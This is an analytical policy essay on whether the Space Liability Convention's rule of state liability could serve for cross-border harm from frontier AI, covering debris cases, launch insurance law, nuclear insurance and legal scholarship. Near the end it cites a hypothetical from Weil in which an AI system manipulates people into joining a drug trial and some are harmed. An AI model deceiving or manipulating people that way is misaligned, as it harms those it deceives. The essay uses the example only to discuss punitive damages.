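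Doubt about an object's origin can delay a claim for months, as it did in Kenya. Governments also have to rule out hoaxes. *History of Space Debris Recoveries* (2026) reports that in 1978 a New Zealand farmer found two pieces of supposed space junk that were aluminium fishing floats his friends had scorched with a welding torch. But Poland, Britain and Australia knew whose debris they had, so uncertainty cannot explain why they made no claim.

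The exclusion of nationals fully explains why the Oteros' government brought no treaty claim against its own country. It also rules out a claim for the woman in Oklahoma who was hit by part of an American rocket. Perry's other examples include Chinese rocket debris that exploded near a Chinese village in 2023. The people who live under the early part of a rocket's path are often citizens of the country that launched it, so the Convention does not cover many of those most at risk.

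Claims under domestic law could in principle replace treaty claims. Of the seven cases, this clearly happened only in Florida, where a treaty claim was not an option for the family. The owner of the damaged car in the Turks and Caicos Islands could have tried to sue SpaceX in the United States, but a lawyer would probably have cost more than the repair.

There is little evidence that operators pay victims directly. SpaceX has a hotline for people who find its debris and has sent staff to collect pieces. It may also have paid for damage through private settlements, which normally leave no public record, so this explanation is plausible but nearly impossible to check.

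Some countries may also have made no claim because they did not want to offend a partner, and Kenya is the most likely example. The French economy ministry is funding a project to help the Kenya Space Agency use its antenna in Nairobi better, according to Space in Africa's *Skynopy and Safran Space Win SkyConnect Kenya Project* (2026). The two countries also signed 11 agreements at a summit in May 2026, which allAfrica's *Ruto Hails Deepening Kenya-France Ties As French Ambassador Suquet Ends Four-Year Tour* (2026) describes as a milestone. A claim for a few cracked walls would have been awkward. But there is no direct evidence that Kenya held back for this reason, and good relations did not stop Britain from complaining about Starship.

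The United States has less reason to avoid offending China than Kenya has to avoid offending France. If the United States also makes no claim over the Minnesota debris, that would suggest that governments stay silent mainly because there is so little damage to claim for.

### Does an unused rule still work?

One reading of this record is that the Convention affects behavior even when nobody files a formal claim. On this reading, governments and companies settle small matters informally and insure against large ones because everyone knows who would have to pay. The law firm E+H takes roughly this view in *Who Is Liable When Things Go Wrong in Outer Space?*, which describes contracts, regulation and insurance as more important in practice than formal claims.

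Carter's prompt offer of help after Skylab fits this reading, as does SpaceX's hotline, though a country or company might do the same to protect its reputation. National legislation is better evidence. Teige (2026) reports in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance* that on 26 November 2026 Estonia's cabinet backed a bill that would let the state recover the full amount of an international compensation payment from a satellite operator, even one not at fault. Governments would have little reason to write such laws if they thought the Convention no longer mattered. Lulu Makapela, in Bratu and colleagues' collection, likewise argues that states need insurance rules so that they do not take on debts for their private companies.

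The opposing reading is that a rule used once in more than fifty years deters very little. The best evidence for this is the Long March 5B. After debris from one of these rockets fell on Côte d'Ivoire, China launched three more in 2021 and 2022 and let the core stage fall uncontrolled each time. Spain closed part of its airspace during the last of these re-entries. The threat of liability evidently did not persuade China to change the design before the next flight.

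The United States has not been much stricter. The FAA proposed a rule on how companies should dispose of debris left in orbit, then withdrew it in January 2026 after the industry objected. If the government had taken its potential liability under the Convention seriously, it would have had a reason to keep the rule.

Liability probably has so little influence because the expected payments are small. An FAA study concluded that by 2035 debris from SpaceX's satellites alone could injure or kill one person every two years. SpaceX disputed the study. If the study is right and each casualty leads to a payment of $10 million, the average cost would be $5 million a year, or about $500 a year for each of the 10,000 satellites SpaceX already has in orbit. Even if every victim received full compensation, few companies would redesign a satellite to save $500 a year.

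The two readings are partly about different things. The Convention could be good at getting victims paid and still do little to prevent accidents, because the expected payments are too low to change anyone's behaviour. There is only poor evidence that it prevents accidents, and little evidence either way on whether it gets victims paid. Côte d'Ivoire counts somewhat against it on compensation, because people there reported damage and there is no sign that anyone compensated them, though the case is weaker if the country was outside the treaty.

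The small number of claims is weak evidence of how well the Convention works. Even if it worked perfectly, there would be almost no claims if debris rarely caused serious damage.

### Small and large AI harm

Suppose an AI treaty used the same rule, and a faulty model caused 200,000 people in one country to lose $50 each. On the background reading, the host state would already have made the developer carry insurance and handle complaints, so most victims would get their money without any contact between governments. On the sceptical reading, most would get nothing, because no ministry takes up a $50 claim and few people sue over so small a loss.

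The debris cases weakly support the sceptical reading for losses of this size, since none of them clearly shows a foreign victim being paid. AI developers do have one incentive to pay that launch companies mostly lack, because they may want to keep selling in the country where their model caused harm. Launch companies rarely sell launches to the people their debris might hit. This incentive gives an AI developer a reason to compensate its own users, but less reason to compensate strangers whom someone else used the model to defraud.

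A government could also combine the losses into one claim for $10 million, which is more than Canada asked for. The Convention does not prevent a state from claiming for many people at once. The government would still need a cheap way to show that the model caused each loss, perhaps by using the developer's logs.

The predictions are different for a rare disaster, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's hospitals for weeks. The background reading implies that the injured government would claim and the host state would negotiate, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954. Host states that foresaw this would require tests and insurance beforehand. The sceptical reading implies that host states would treat the disaster as too unlikely to plan for, then resist paying because the bill was large.

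Sean O'Keefe, a former head of NASA, told Gebrekidan that people cannot imagine such things happening to them, and that debris falling on a major city would change everything. If he is right, liability for rare disasters will do little to prevent the first one. Past debris falls cannot show whether the host state would pay afterwards, because none has caused a loss on that scale.

A lack of claims would also mean something different under an AI treaty. Nobody can be sure whether the Convention is rarely used because it works or because debris does so little damage. AI already causes many more losses than falling rockets do, so a lack of harm would be a poor explanation if an AI treaty produced no claims in its first ten years. The treaty could require each host state to publish what its developers had paid to people abroad, which would help show whether they were compensating victims informally.

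## How national laws pass a state's liability on to launch companies

A government that has to pay under the Convention for a private company's accident can recover the money from the company only under national law. Most states that host launches provide for this through a licence. To get one, the company has to pass a safety review, buy insurance that protects the government as well as itself, and agree to repay the government for claims. In return, many governments promise to cover the part of a very large loss that exceeds the insurance.

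These national laws do not reduce what the launching state owes abroad, which Stephan Hobe, in Bratu and colleagues' collection, calls "in principle unlimited". A cap on the company's liability only determines how the company and the taxpayer split the cost.

### The American system

The United States built its domestic system more than a decade after joining the Convention. In 1984, Congress authorized the Department of Transportation to license private launches, and in 1988 it added compulsory insurance and government cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) attributes the 1988 law partly to the country's treaty obligations.

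The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the US Department of Transportation, issues launch licences. Anyone launching from American territory needs one, and American companies need one wherever they launch. The FAA assesses the danger to the public, consults other departments about national security and foreign policy, reviews the payload and the environmental effects, and decides how much insurance the company must carry. It can also suspend a licence or fine the company. In 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for allegedly breaking its licence conditions on two launches.

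Section 50914 of the federal space code (U.S. Code, *Acquiring United States Government property and services*) requires launch companies to carry insurance up to the "maximum probable loss". The FAA's current rules (eCFR, *Financial Responsibility*) define this as the largest loss to outsiders with at least a one in ten million chance of happening. A company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover for outsiders' claims, plus $100 million for damage to government property, and it can buy less if that much isn't available at a reasonable price. In practice, the FAA often requires about $100 million, according to *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee's report to the agency.

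The launch company's insurance policy must protect the US government at no cost to the government, and the insurer must still pay if the company goes bankrupt. The policy covers injury, including mental anguish, and damage to tangible property. The companies involved in the launch also waive claims against one another, so the insurance money is mainly for those not involved in the launch.

Under the FAA's rules, a launch company keeps "ultimate responsibility" for liability that the United States incurs because of the launch, even if the company has bought insurance. The biggest exception is for losses that the government has promised to cover.

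Under section 50915, the government pays outsiders' successful claims above the required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* reproduces the text as of April 2026. *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put this limit at $3.1 billion in 2017, and with consumer-price inflation it is now about $4 billion. The government does not cover claims caused by the company's wilful misconduct, and it pays other claims only if Congress provides the money.

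The promise also applies only if the FAA receives a complete licence application by 30 September 2028. Congress extended this deadline nine times between 1999 and 2024, so companies have good reason to expect another extension, though they are not entitled to one.

If a loss exceeds the government's share, the company is again liable for the rest. Cackley testified for the GAO that federal law does not require the company to insure this part.

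For a launch into orbit, the required insurance can end 30 days after the rocket releases its payload. After that, the government's promise covers claims from the first dollar. The Falcon 9 stage that broke up over Poland in February 2025 came down 18 days after launch, so the required policy should still have been in force. If an American rocket part stayed in orbit for 16 years, as the French ring found in Kenya apparently did, there might be no insurance to cover the damage it caused when it fell.

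### An accident that does $2 billion of damage

Suppose an American company launches a rocket from Florida with the $100 million of third-party liability insurance the FAA required. The rocket falls on a port in another country and causes $2 billion in damage. The company may have been careless, but it did not commit wilful misconduct.

The victims could sue the company in an American federal court. If they won $2 billion, the insurer would pay the first $100 million. The other $1.9 billion is below the government's limit of about $4 billion, so the company would pay nothing if Congress provided the money.

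Congress would probably have to vote on the payment. Once a court ruling indicates that the claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan, and special rules limit how long senators can delay it. The clause on payments adjusts the $1.5 billion limit for inflation, but the clause on compensation plans does not. Read literally, the law would let the plan cover only $1.5 billion, and Congress would have to find the remaining $400 million some other way. If Congress refused to pay anything, the company would still owe the victims $1.9 billion.

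The victims' state could instead claim the whole $2 billion from the United States. The Convention does not limit the claim to the company's insurance or to the money Congress has appropriated, and a state cannot use its own law to justify not performing a treaty. The United States would collect $100 million from the insurer, since the policy also covers the government, and would have to pay the rest itself.

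| What happens | Insurer pays | US government pays | Company pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims sue the company and Congress provides the money | $100 million | $1.9 billion | Nothing |
| Victims sue the company and Congress refuses | $100 million | Nothing | $1.9 billion, or as much as it has |
| The victims' state claims from Washington | $100 million | $1.9 billion | Probably nothing |

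The last row is "probably nothing" rather than "nothing" because American law doesn't clearly cover a treaty claim. The FAA's rules excuse the company from repaying claims payable under section 50915, but that section covers claims against the company and its partners, and a claim under the Convention is against the United States. A Convention claim also goes through diplomats, so there may be no court ruling to start the President's 90 days. Congress had the treaties in mind in 1988 and presumably meant to protect the company either way, but a government that had just paid $1.9 billion could argue for billing the company.

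The victims' state would do best to claim directly from the US government. If its citizens sued first and Congress then refused to pay, a start-up might be able to pay them little beyond the $100 million, and the Convention's one-year limit would probably have passed.

In a larger accident, the company would also have to pay a share of the damage without insurance. If the damage came to $6 billion, the insurer would pay $100 million, the government about $4 billion and the company about $1.9 billion. The United States would still owe the victims' state the full $6 billion.

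### Britain, France and the European Union

Britain also makes launch companies repay the government. The Outer Space Act 1986 introduced this duty and now mainly covers British companies' activities abroad. The Space Industry Act 2018 imposes the same duty on companies that operate from British soil. According to Perry, Britain and Denmark also make the operator itself liable for damage on the ground, without proof of fault.

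The 2018 Act allowed the regulator to limit the repayment in each licence, but did not require it to. John Grady, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to replace "may" with "must". He told the House of Commons in July 2025 that some claims were too large for a company to insure against on a sensible basis (Parallel Parliament, 2025). According to the official notes to the UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill* (2025), the limit applies to what the company must repay the government and other public bodies. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* (2025) on 18 December 2025 and took effect on 18 February 2026, as European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports.

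Before the new Act, the government's policy was already that every licence should contain a limit on liability, according to a committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1*. ISS Tracker's *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market* makes the change sound larger than it was by describing companies as having faced unlimited liability until then. The Act made this policy a legal requirement, which matters to investors because a minister can change a policy without asking Parliament.

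The Act does not set the amount. Joanne Wheeler, a space lawyer, told ISS Tracker that the limit was €60 million, or about $71 million, and that it would probably change as part of wider reforms. Under that limit, a British company that caused the $2 billion accident would repay its government $71 million, and taxpayers would pay more than $1.9 billion.

France divides liability similarly under its Space Operations Act of 2008. The operator is liable without fault for damage on the ground, and the state guarantees the part above a ceiling. French budget law lets the government set the ceiling in each authorisation between €50 million and €70 million. The guarantee has no upper limit, but the operator loses it for intentional wrongdoing. It also covers only operations from France, from elsewhere in the European Economic Area, or from facilities under French jurisdiction, so a company that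 launches from anywhere else may not be covered.

| | Company's share | Government's share | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Required insurance of up to $500 million, and anything above the government's share | The next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, if Congress provides it | Covers applications completed by 30 September 2028 |
| United Kingdom | Up to the limit in the licence, reported as €60 million | The rest | None |
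| France | Up to a ceiling of €50 million to €70 million | The rest | None |

The American promise is the least generous of the three, and the only one that depends on a special vote. The GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Act* (2012) also compared it with the promises of China, France and Russia, none of which limited government cover. The report noted that no third-party claim had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so nobody knew whether the governments would keep their promises.

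The proposed EU Space Act would keep these national limits, because it leaves how liability is divided between companies and governments largely to national law. The European Commission published the proposal in June 2025, with common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact that would apply from 2030.

### Whether caps subsidise risk

Governments charge launch companies no premium for covering losses above the required insurance, so the cover is a subsidy. Its size depends on how accurate the FAA's estimates are. The required insurance should be high enough that the chance of a larger loss is below one in ten million per launch. If the government's share is at most $4 billion, its expected cost is then less than $400 per launch.

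This figure could be much too low. The FAA has valued each casualty at $3 million since 1986, and casualties determine about 80% of its insurance requirements for the flight itself. The industry committee cites an average American aviation settlement of $5.2 million and a federal estimate of $7.5 million for the value of a life, but it wants to keep $3 million so that premiums do not rise. The GAO has warned that an outdated value could leave companies with too little insurance and the government with too much risk. The Congressional Research Service reported that the GAO's recommendations were still open in June 2025.

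The committee would also raise the probability threshold from one in ten million to one in a million. It fairly objects to how the FAA chose the current number. In 1996 the FAA rejected one in a million because that threshold would have reduced the required insurance to zero, which the agency did not think Congress had intended. The committee notes that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 have injured no uninvolved member of the public. That is a good record, but 1,000 launches provide very little evidence about a one in ten million event.

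The effect on safety depends on whether the company could pay a large claim. A start-up with $50 million could never pay $1.9 billion, so the prospect of owing that much adds little to its fear of bankruptcy, and government cover mostly helps its victims. SpaceX could pay, so a cap removes a real reason for a company of that size to spend more on safety. The licence is supposed to make up for this by requiring the precautions directly.

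*More Than a Wing and a Prayer*, an economics paper on the American system, gives another reason to share the cost. It treats the danger to the public as a joint product of the company and the government, because the government carries out some of the safety procedures during a launch. A government that helps decide when to destroy a failing rocket is partly responsible for where the pieces land.

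Defenders of liability caps usually argue that caps keep launches at home, where the government can supervise them. Perry warns that differences between national rules could lead to a race to the bottom. If unlimited liability drove companies to a country with weak safety reviews, people under the flight path would be worse off.

This defence works better for some states than others. If a German company moved its launches from Scotland to Norway, Britain would lose the right to supervise them but would usually stop being a launching state too, so its taxpayers would face less risk. Britain's cap is easier to explain as support for an industry it wants. The United States has more reason to worry about losing supervision, because on the prevailing view it remains liable for American companies that launch abroad. But it already requires those companies to get an American licence, so a company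 would have to change its nationality to escape that requirement.

### The links that exist for frontier AI

The United States is the main host state for frontier AI, and in 2026 it gained some control over which models companies release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

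The AI framework is a less transparent kind of licensing than the FAA's. A launch company can read the FAA's rules, knows that the agency normally has 180 days to decide, and can find out what it must prove. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the AI framework, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). The Anthropic episode showed that the government can take a model off the market for 19 days, but it did not establish what a developer must do to keep one available.

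AI also has the beginning of a safety review. Companies made voluntary safety commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters (December 2026), in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", reports that six of them agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

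None of these measures, as reported, requires developers to insure against harm to outsiders or commits the government to help with a very large loss. Developers also have no duty to repay the government for foreign claims, because no treaty makes the government pay them.

Liability for rockets came before launch licences, but the United States has begun to control AI releases without accepting any liability for them. These controls could make a liability treaty easier to carry out, since the government would already have some of the powers it needed, but they also give it less reason to want one.

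Early access could still weaken a government's legal position under the ordinary rule of due diligence. A government that had a dangerous model for 30 days and let the company release it would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. However, the secrecy around the framework would make it difficult to prove what the government had learned.

### Trout's lessons from nuclear insurance

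Nuclear power may be the closest American model for the missing financial links. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a legal cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's liability is already limited to what it can pay before going bankrupt. A legal cap well above that level, with compulsory insurance, would give victims more than they could collect now. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly make them do less. Making only the developer liable should reduce litigation and keep insurance affordable. It would also give companies that deploy models less reason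 to take care, though Trout cites research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

Trout thinks the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, because they spend less on avoiding it. Insurance would also help with this, because a premium would turn an uncertain future loss into a bill they have to pay now. Insurers would also want to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as they have done in the nuclear industry. That industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once helped get a utility's chief executive dismissed by sharing its ignored warnings with the company's board and the regulator.

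An insurer acting as an accident inspector would have to pay for the damage if it missed a serious flaw, while an auditor in the White House accord may lose a client or its reputation.

The FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002) gives a history of nuclear liability cover that supports part of Trout's case. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined $60 million of private insurance, the most then available, with $500 million from the government. The sponsors chose $500 million arbitrarily, as a figure that would not frighten Congress or the public. From 1975, Congress also made operators promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. By 1982 there were 80 reactors, so these promises came to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, they replaced the government's share entirely. As of 2002, the government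 had never paid a claim for a commercial nuclear accident.

This suggests that a host state could begin with a large promise and reduce it as the industry grew. It also suggests that a government without a reliable estimate of the maximum probable loss could require each developer to buy as much insurance as the market offers, as Congress did with nuclear plants.

But nuclear insurers could work from a 1957 government study, which estimated that the worst accident it considered would cost about $7 billion, with odds of one in a billion per year. Those numbers were rough, but engineers could debate the physical factors behind them, such as pipes, containment walls and wind. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI model that strangers can use for almost anything. Trout expects insurers to develop risk models for AI because they would have little past data to rely on. They might instead refuse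 to sell the cover.

### What insurers will cover now

Insurers have been cautious so far. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though some of its sources thought the figure was lower. The next month the newspaper reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

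In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI product, such as a customer-service chatbot, performs badly. This insurance is useful to a company that deploys a chatbot but does little for a foreign hospital that has no contract with anyone involved.

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not absorb a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Rockets are easier to insure in this respect because a failed launch usually drops its debris in one area. A flaw in a widely used model could harm customers of every insurer on the same day, so spreading the policies among more insurers would help less than usual.

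If OpenAI really had $300 million in cover, Trout's illustrative cap of $200 billion is more than 600 times as much. Pooling would make up the difference less easily than it did for nuclear power, because there are far fewer frontier developers than there were reactors. If the five American developers in the accord shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion. Google could probably pay that, but a younger company might not survive it. Under a treaty like the Convention, the United States would owe foreign victims whatever the developers could not pay.

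## Arguments for and against making states pay for AI harm

Hardly anyone has written about applying the Convention's rule to frontier AI. Li and Wedenig apply space law to AI that controls spacecraft, a much narrower subject. The arguments for and against making host states pay come mostly from work on related problems, such as autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and most of that work relies on other areas of law.

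### How four authors use the Convention

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, comes closest to endorsing the Convention as a model for AI harm. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), he calls it "an interesting model", but only in one passage. His main proposal is an international agency, like the one for nuclear energy, that would enforce a few worldwide prohibitions on dangerous AI.

According to Chesterman, under present law a state owes other states due diligence when no treaty applies. If it has met that duty and an accident or a criminal still causes harm, it owes the states at risk a warning and nothing more. He applies this to cases ranging from an AI system that pollutes a river to one that seizes military equipment, and concedes that a warning may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. On this account, the Soviet Union owed Canada a warning about Cosmos 954, but without a treaty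 it might not have owed anything for the clean-up.

The most developed argument for state liability is about weapons. An autonomous weapon might misclassify a cruise ship as a warship and sink it, and nobody could be convicted of a war crime if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposes that a state using such a weapon should pay for serious violations of the laws of war, without proof of fault. She bases this on the general law of state responsibility and on domestic rules about dangerous activities. She does not need the Convention, because a state is already responsible for the weapons its own forces use. A private AI developer's conduct does not count as the state's in this way. Her rule also requires a violation of the laws of war, while the Convention requires only damage.

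*Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) examines state-sponsored cyberattacks too small to count as a use of force. One example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. The US government blamed North Korea but did not say which rule of international law North Korea had broken. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", which is not a legal term.

Walton cites the Convention as one of several treaties with a strict standard, and Canada's Cosmos 954 claim as an example of the argument that absolute liability applies to dangerous activities in general. She proposes that a state be absolutely liable for attacks attributable to it, but owe only due diligence for attacks by private people on its territory. She argues that any state can refrain from attacking, but that stopping private attacks is much harder and could reduce people's privacy and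 open access to the internet.

Under Walton's scheme, a host state would have to pay if its intelligence service used a model to wreck a foreign hospital's computers. If criminals did the same with a model that a private company had released, the host state would pay only if it had been careless, which is roughly the present law. Walton therefore argues for more state liability but opposes the part of the Convention that matters most for frontier AI, which makes states liable for harm caused by private companies.

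Her proposal to reserve absolute liability for activities that bring society little benefit is a weak reason to exempt AI. AI plainly brings a lot of benefit, but so do weather and communications satellites, and the Convention makes launching states absolutely liable for those. Her point about privacy is much better.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines compensation for cross-border AI harm but does not discuss the Convention. Tran draws comparisons with compensation funds for Covid-19 vaccine injuries, the International Monetary Fund's response to financial crises, the nuclear liability treaties, and environmental law. Tran expects AI to need some mix of strict liability, shared funds and international risk-sharing, but deliberately does not propose a design. The omission of the Convention matters because the nuclear treaties make the plant's operator pay first, with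 governments as backup, while the Convention lets the victim's government claim directly from the launching state.

### The case for making host states pay

An AI developer's fault is hard for outsiders to prove. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under American law, a victim normally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A foreign victim would need evidence that the developer holds, and no one has yet settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

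Even with all the evidence, the victim might lose because, as Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, courts ask narrow questions about care. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Likewise, if a developer had run all the usual safety tests and a criminal then got round the safeguards, a court would probably not consider whether the developer should have released the model at all. Liability without fault makes the developer, or the state, consider that question in advance. Crootof similarly argues that a state that pays for every accident involving its autonomous weapons has a reason to use them less often as well as more carefully.

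Claimants would still have to prove causation under absolute liability. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, and the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

These arguments support liability without fault equally well whether the state or the developer pays. The case for making the state pay also depends on the state being able to supervise the developer and having more money.

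Crootof argues that a state is best placed to ensure that its weapons are well designed and properly used. A host state has less control over a private laboratory than over its own army, but far more than any foreign government has. In June 2026, for example, the United States could force Anthropic to withdraw two models, which Kenya could not have done. Foreigners also have no vote in the host state, so its government has little political reason to protect them, but a duty to pay them for harm would give it a financial reason.

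Weil argues that officials respond more to political pressure than to financial costs, so liability deters governments less than it deters companies. China's conduct supports this view, since it kept letting the core stages of its Long March 5B rockets fall uncontrolled despite being liable under the convention for any damage they caused on the ground. Delay may weaken deterrence further. Canada waited more than three years for compensation after Cosmos 954 crashed, and an official who approves a risky AI model may have left office before the state has to pay.

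The best reply is that states can pass their liability on to companies, as they do for launches. A treaty on AI harm could work mostly through the insurance and repayment terms that a finance ministry imposed on developers.

One argument for making states pay is that they can tax and borrow, so they can cover claims that would bankrupt a developer. A state will also still exist when a slow claim ends.

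### Objections and replies

Much of the harm from AI depends on a user who decides to commit a crime, whereas a falling rocket stage can destroy a house without anyone misusing it. American courts disagree about how far manufacturers should be liable when people misuse their products. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts tend to excuse the manufacturer if the misuse was unforeseeable, and U.S. states differ on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. AI developers would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because many of them have publicly warned about it.

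Under the Convention, a launching state would have to pay even if a saboteur brought down its satellite. It is fair to treat AI the same way when a model gives an attacker a new ability, but much less fair when it drafts a fraudulent email that the criminal could have written in ten minutes. A treaty could cover only harm that the attacker could not have caused without the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe such a case, in which someone uses a poorly safeguarded system to make a computer worm they could not otherwise have built. The rule is sensible but would be expensive to apply, since the parties would have to argue about what the attacker could have done alone.

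Walton warns that holding states responsible for too many cyberattacks might encourage them to severely restrict internet use. Similarly, a host state that paid for every crime committed with its companies' models would want to know what every user was asking, including users abroad, even though nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. This loss of privacy is the best argument against a broad rule, and neither insurance nor a limit on payments would prevent it.

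Another objection is that harm caused by software is harder to trace than harm caused by a fallen satellite. Canada had pieces of Cosmos 954 to show where it came from, but malicious code may carry no reliable sign of who wrote it, let alone which AI model helped. The FBI linked the Sony attack to North Korea by comparing its code and infrastructure with those of earlier attacks, but Walton notes that some experts still thought the United States had blamed the wrong country or assigned blame too soon.

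Chesterman suggests requiring every AI system's conduct worldwide to be traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. That could work for models that run on a company's own servers, where it can keep logs. But because the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to obey, the requirement would do little about someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately.

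However, the lack of wreckage is a problem for company liability as well as state liability, because a victim who cannot identify the model cannot sue its developer. If anything, the problem favours the shared funds that Tran discusses, which, with enough money, could compensate people for harm that nobody can trace.

The losses might also be too large for any government to cover. Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the bill would be $10 trillion, more than the US government spends in a year. The Convention sets no ceiling on liability, but a promise to pay unlimited damages on that scale would not be credible. Victims would still be better off with partial payment from a state than with a claim against a bankrupt company, so this objection is a reason to cap state liability at a credible amount rather than reject it.

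Inability to pay especially weakens the claim that liability prevents disasters, because a debt that a company or state could never pay does not deter it. To address this, Weil proposes charging for near misses. He imagines an AI system that has trouble finding volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining, some of whom then suffer serious side effects. A court would award the injured people ordinary compensation and add punitive damages for the much larger catastrophe that the same kind of deceit could have caused.

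This depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest loss a company can insure. If there are only ten, they can account for one ten times as large. With a maximum insurable loss of $1 billion, those catastrophes would cost $1 trillion and $10 billion respectively.

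The Convention does not provide for punitive damages. Under Article XII, a host state would pay for the harm that occurred but not for a greater harm that was narrowly avoided. States could add punitive damages to an AI treaty, but a government reluctant to pay for actual harm would be very unlikely to agree to pay for near misses as well.

Tran presses the objection about taxpayers hardest. If governments pay for harm that AI companies cause, the public bears the losses while shareholders keep the profits, and the companies may take less care. Tran finds public money easier to justify for vaccines, where a failure to act quickly hurts everyone, than for products that private companies develop mainly for profit. The exceptions are cases where the government is closely involved, for example because it helped develop the system or uses it.

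But taxpayers somewhere will probably pay either way. If attackers use an American model to shut down a Kenyan hospital and the developer does not pay, the cost falls on Kenya's health budget and the patients. American taxpayers at least share in the industry's jobs and tax revenue, and they can vote for stricter rules. Tran's objection is therefore a good reason to make companies repay the host state, but not to leave the loss where it fell. The objection would still have some force in practice, because the United States, Britain and France all limit what launch companies have to repay.

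### Making developers pay instead

Weil proposes treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The developer would pay for the harm even if it had followed every accepted safety practice. Weil thinks this matters because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company can follow the best available practice and still release something dangerous. He also argues that developers know their systems better than any regulator, and that liability gives them a reason to act on what they know.

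In July 2026 an American nonprofit turned a similar idea into a draft law for state legislatures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to 500 people, in one event or over twelve months of a single developer's models operating;
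- property damage of more than $1 billion over twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A frontier developer is one that has carried out a training run that used more than a set amount of computing, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. If one developer builds on another's model, each would be liable for the whole loss, and they could divide it between themselves afterwards, much as launching states can. A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm done with modified versions. Users, cloud companies and businesses that only deploy a model would not be liable under the act, though other laws would still apply to them.

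The bill does not mention foreign victims. It would apply if the harm happened in the state that enacted it, if it happened to a resident of that state, or if the model was available there. Read literally, the last condition covers deaths anywhere in the world, because nearly every commercial model is available in states such as California.

The definition of infrastructure is narrower. The bill uses a federal definition that covers systems vital to the United States, and adds assets vital to the state that passes the law. An attack that blacked out Nairobi would not qualify under this definition, however long the blackout lasted. Kenyans would instead have to show 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill apparently lets them count deaths in other countries caused by the same developer's models, which would help if the harm was widespread, but they would first have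 to find out about those deaths.

A judge might also refuse to read the bill so broadly. American courts are often reluctant to apply American law to injuries abroad. Crootof notes that the Supreme Court has restricted the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, to claims with a strong enough connection to the United States. A developer that trained its model in California would be easier to sue than most defendants in those cases, but foreign victims would probably have to litigate whether the bill covered them before a court considered their injuries.

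The table compares the bill with a treaty that simply copied the Convention.

| | Model bill, if a US state enacted it | Treaty copying the Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The developer | The host state |
| Who brings the claim | The victims, alone or as a group | The victims' government |
| Proof of fault | Not required | Not required |
| Smallest claim | Only harm above the bill's thresholds | No minimum |
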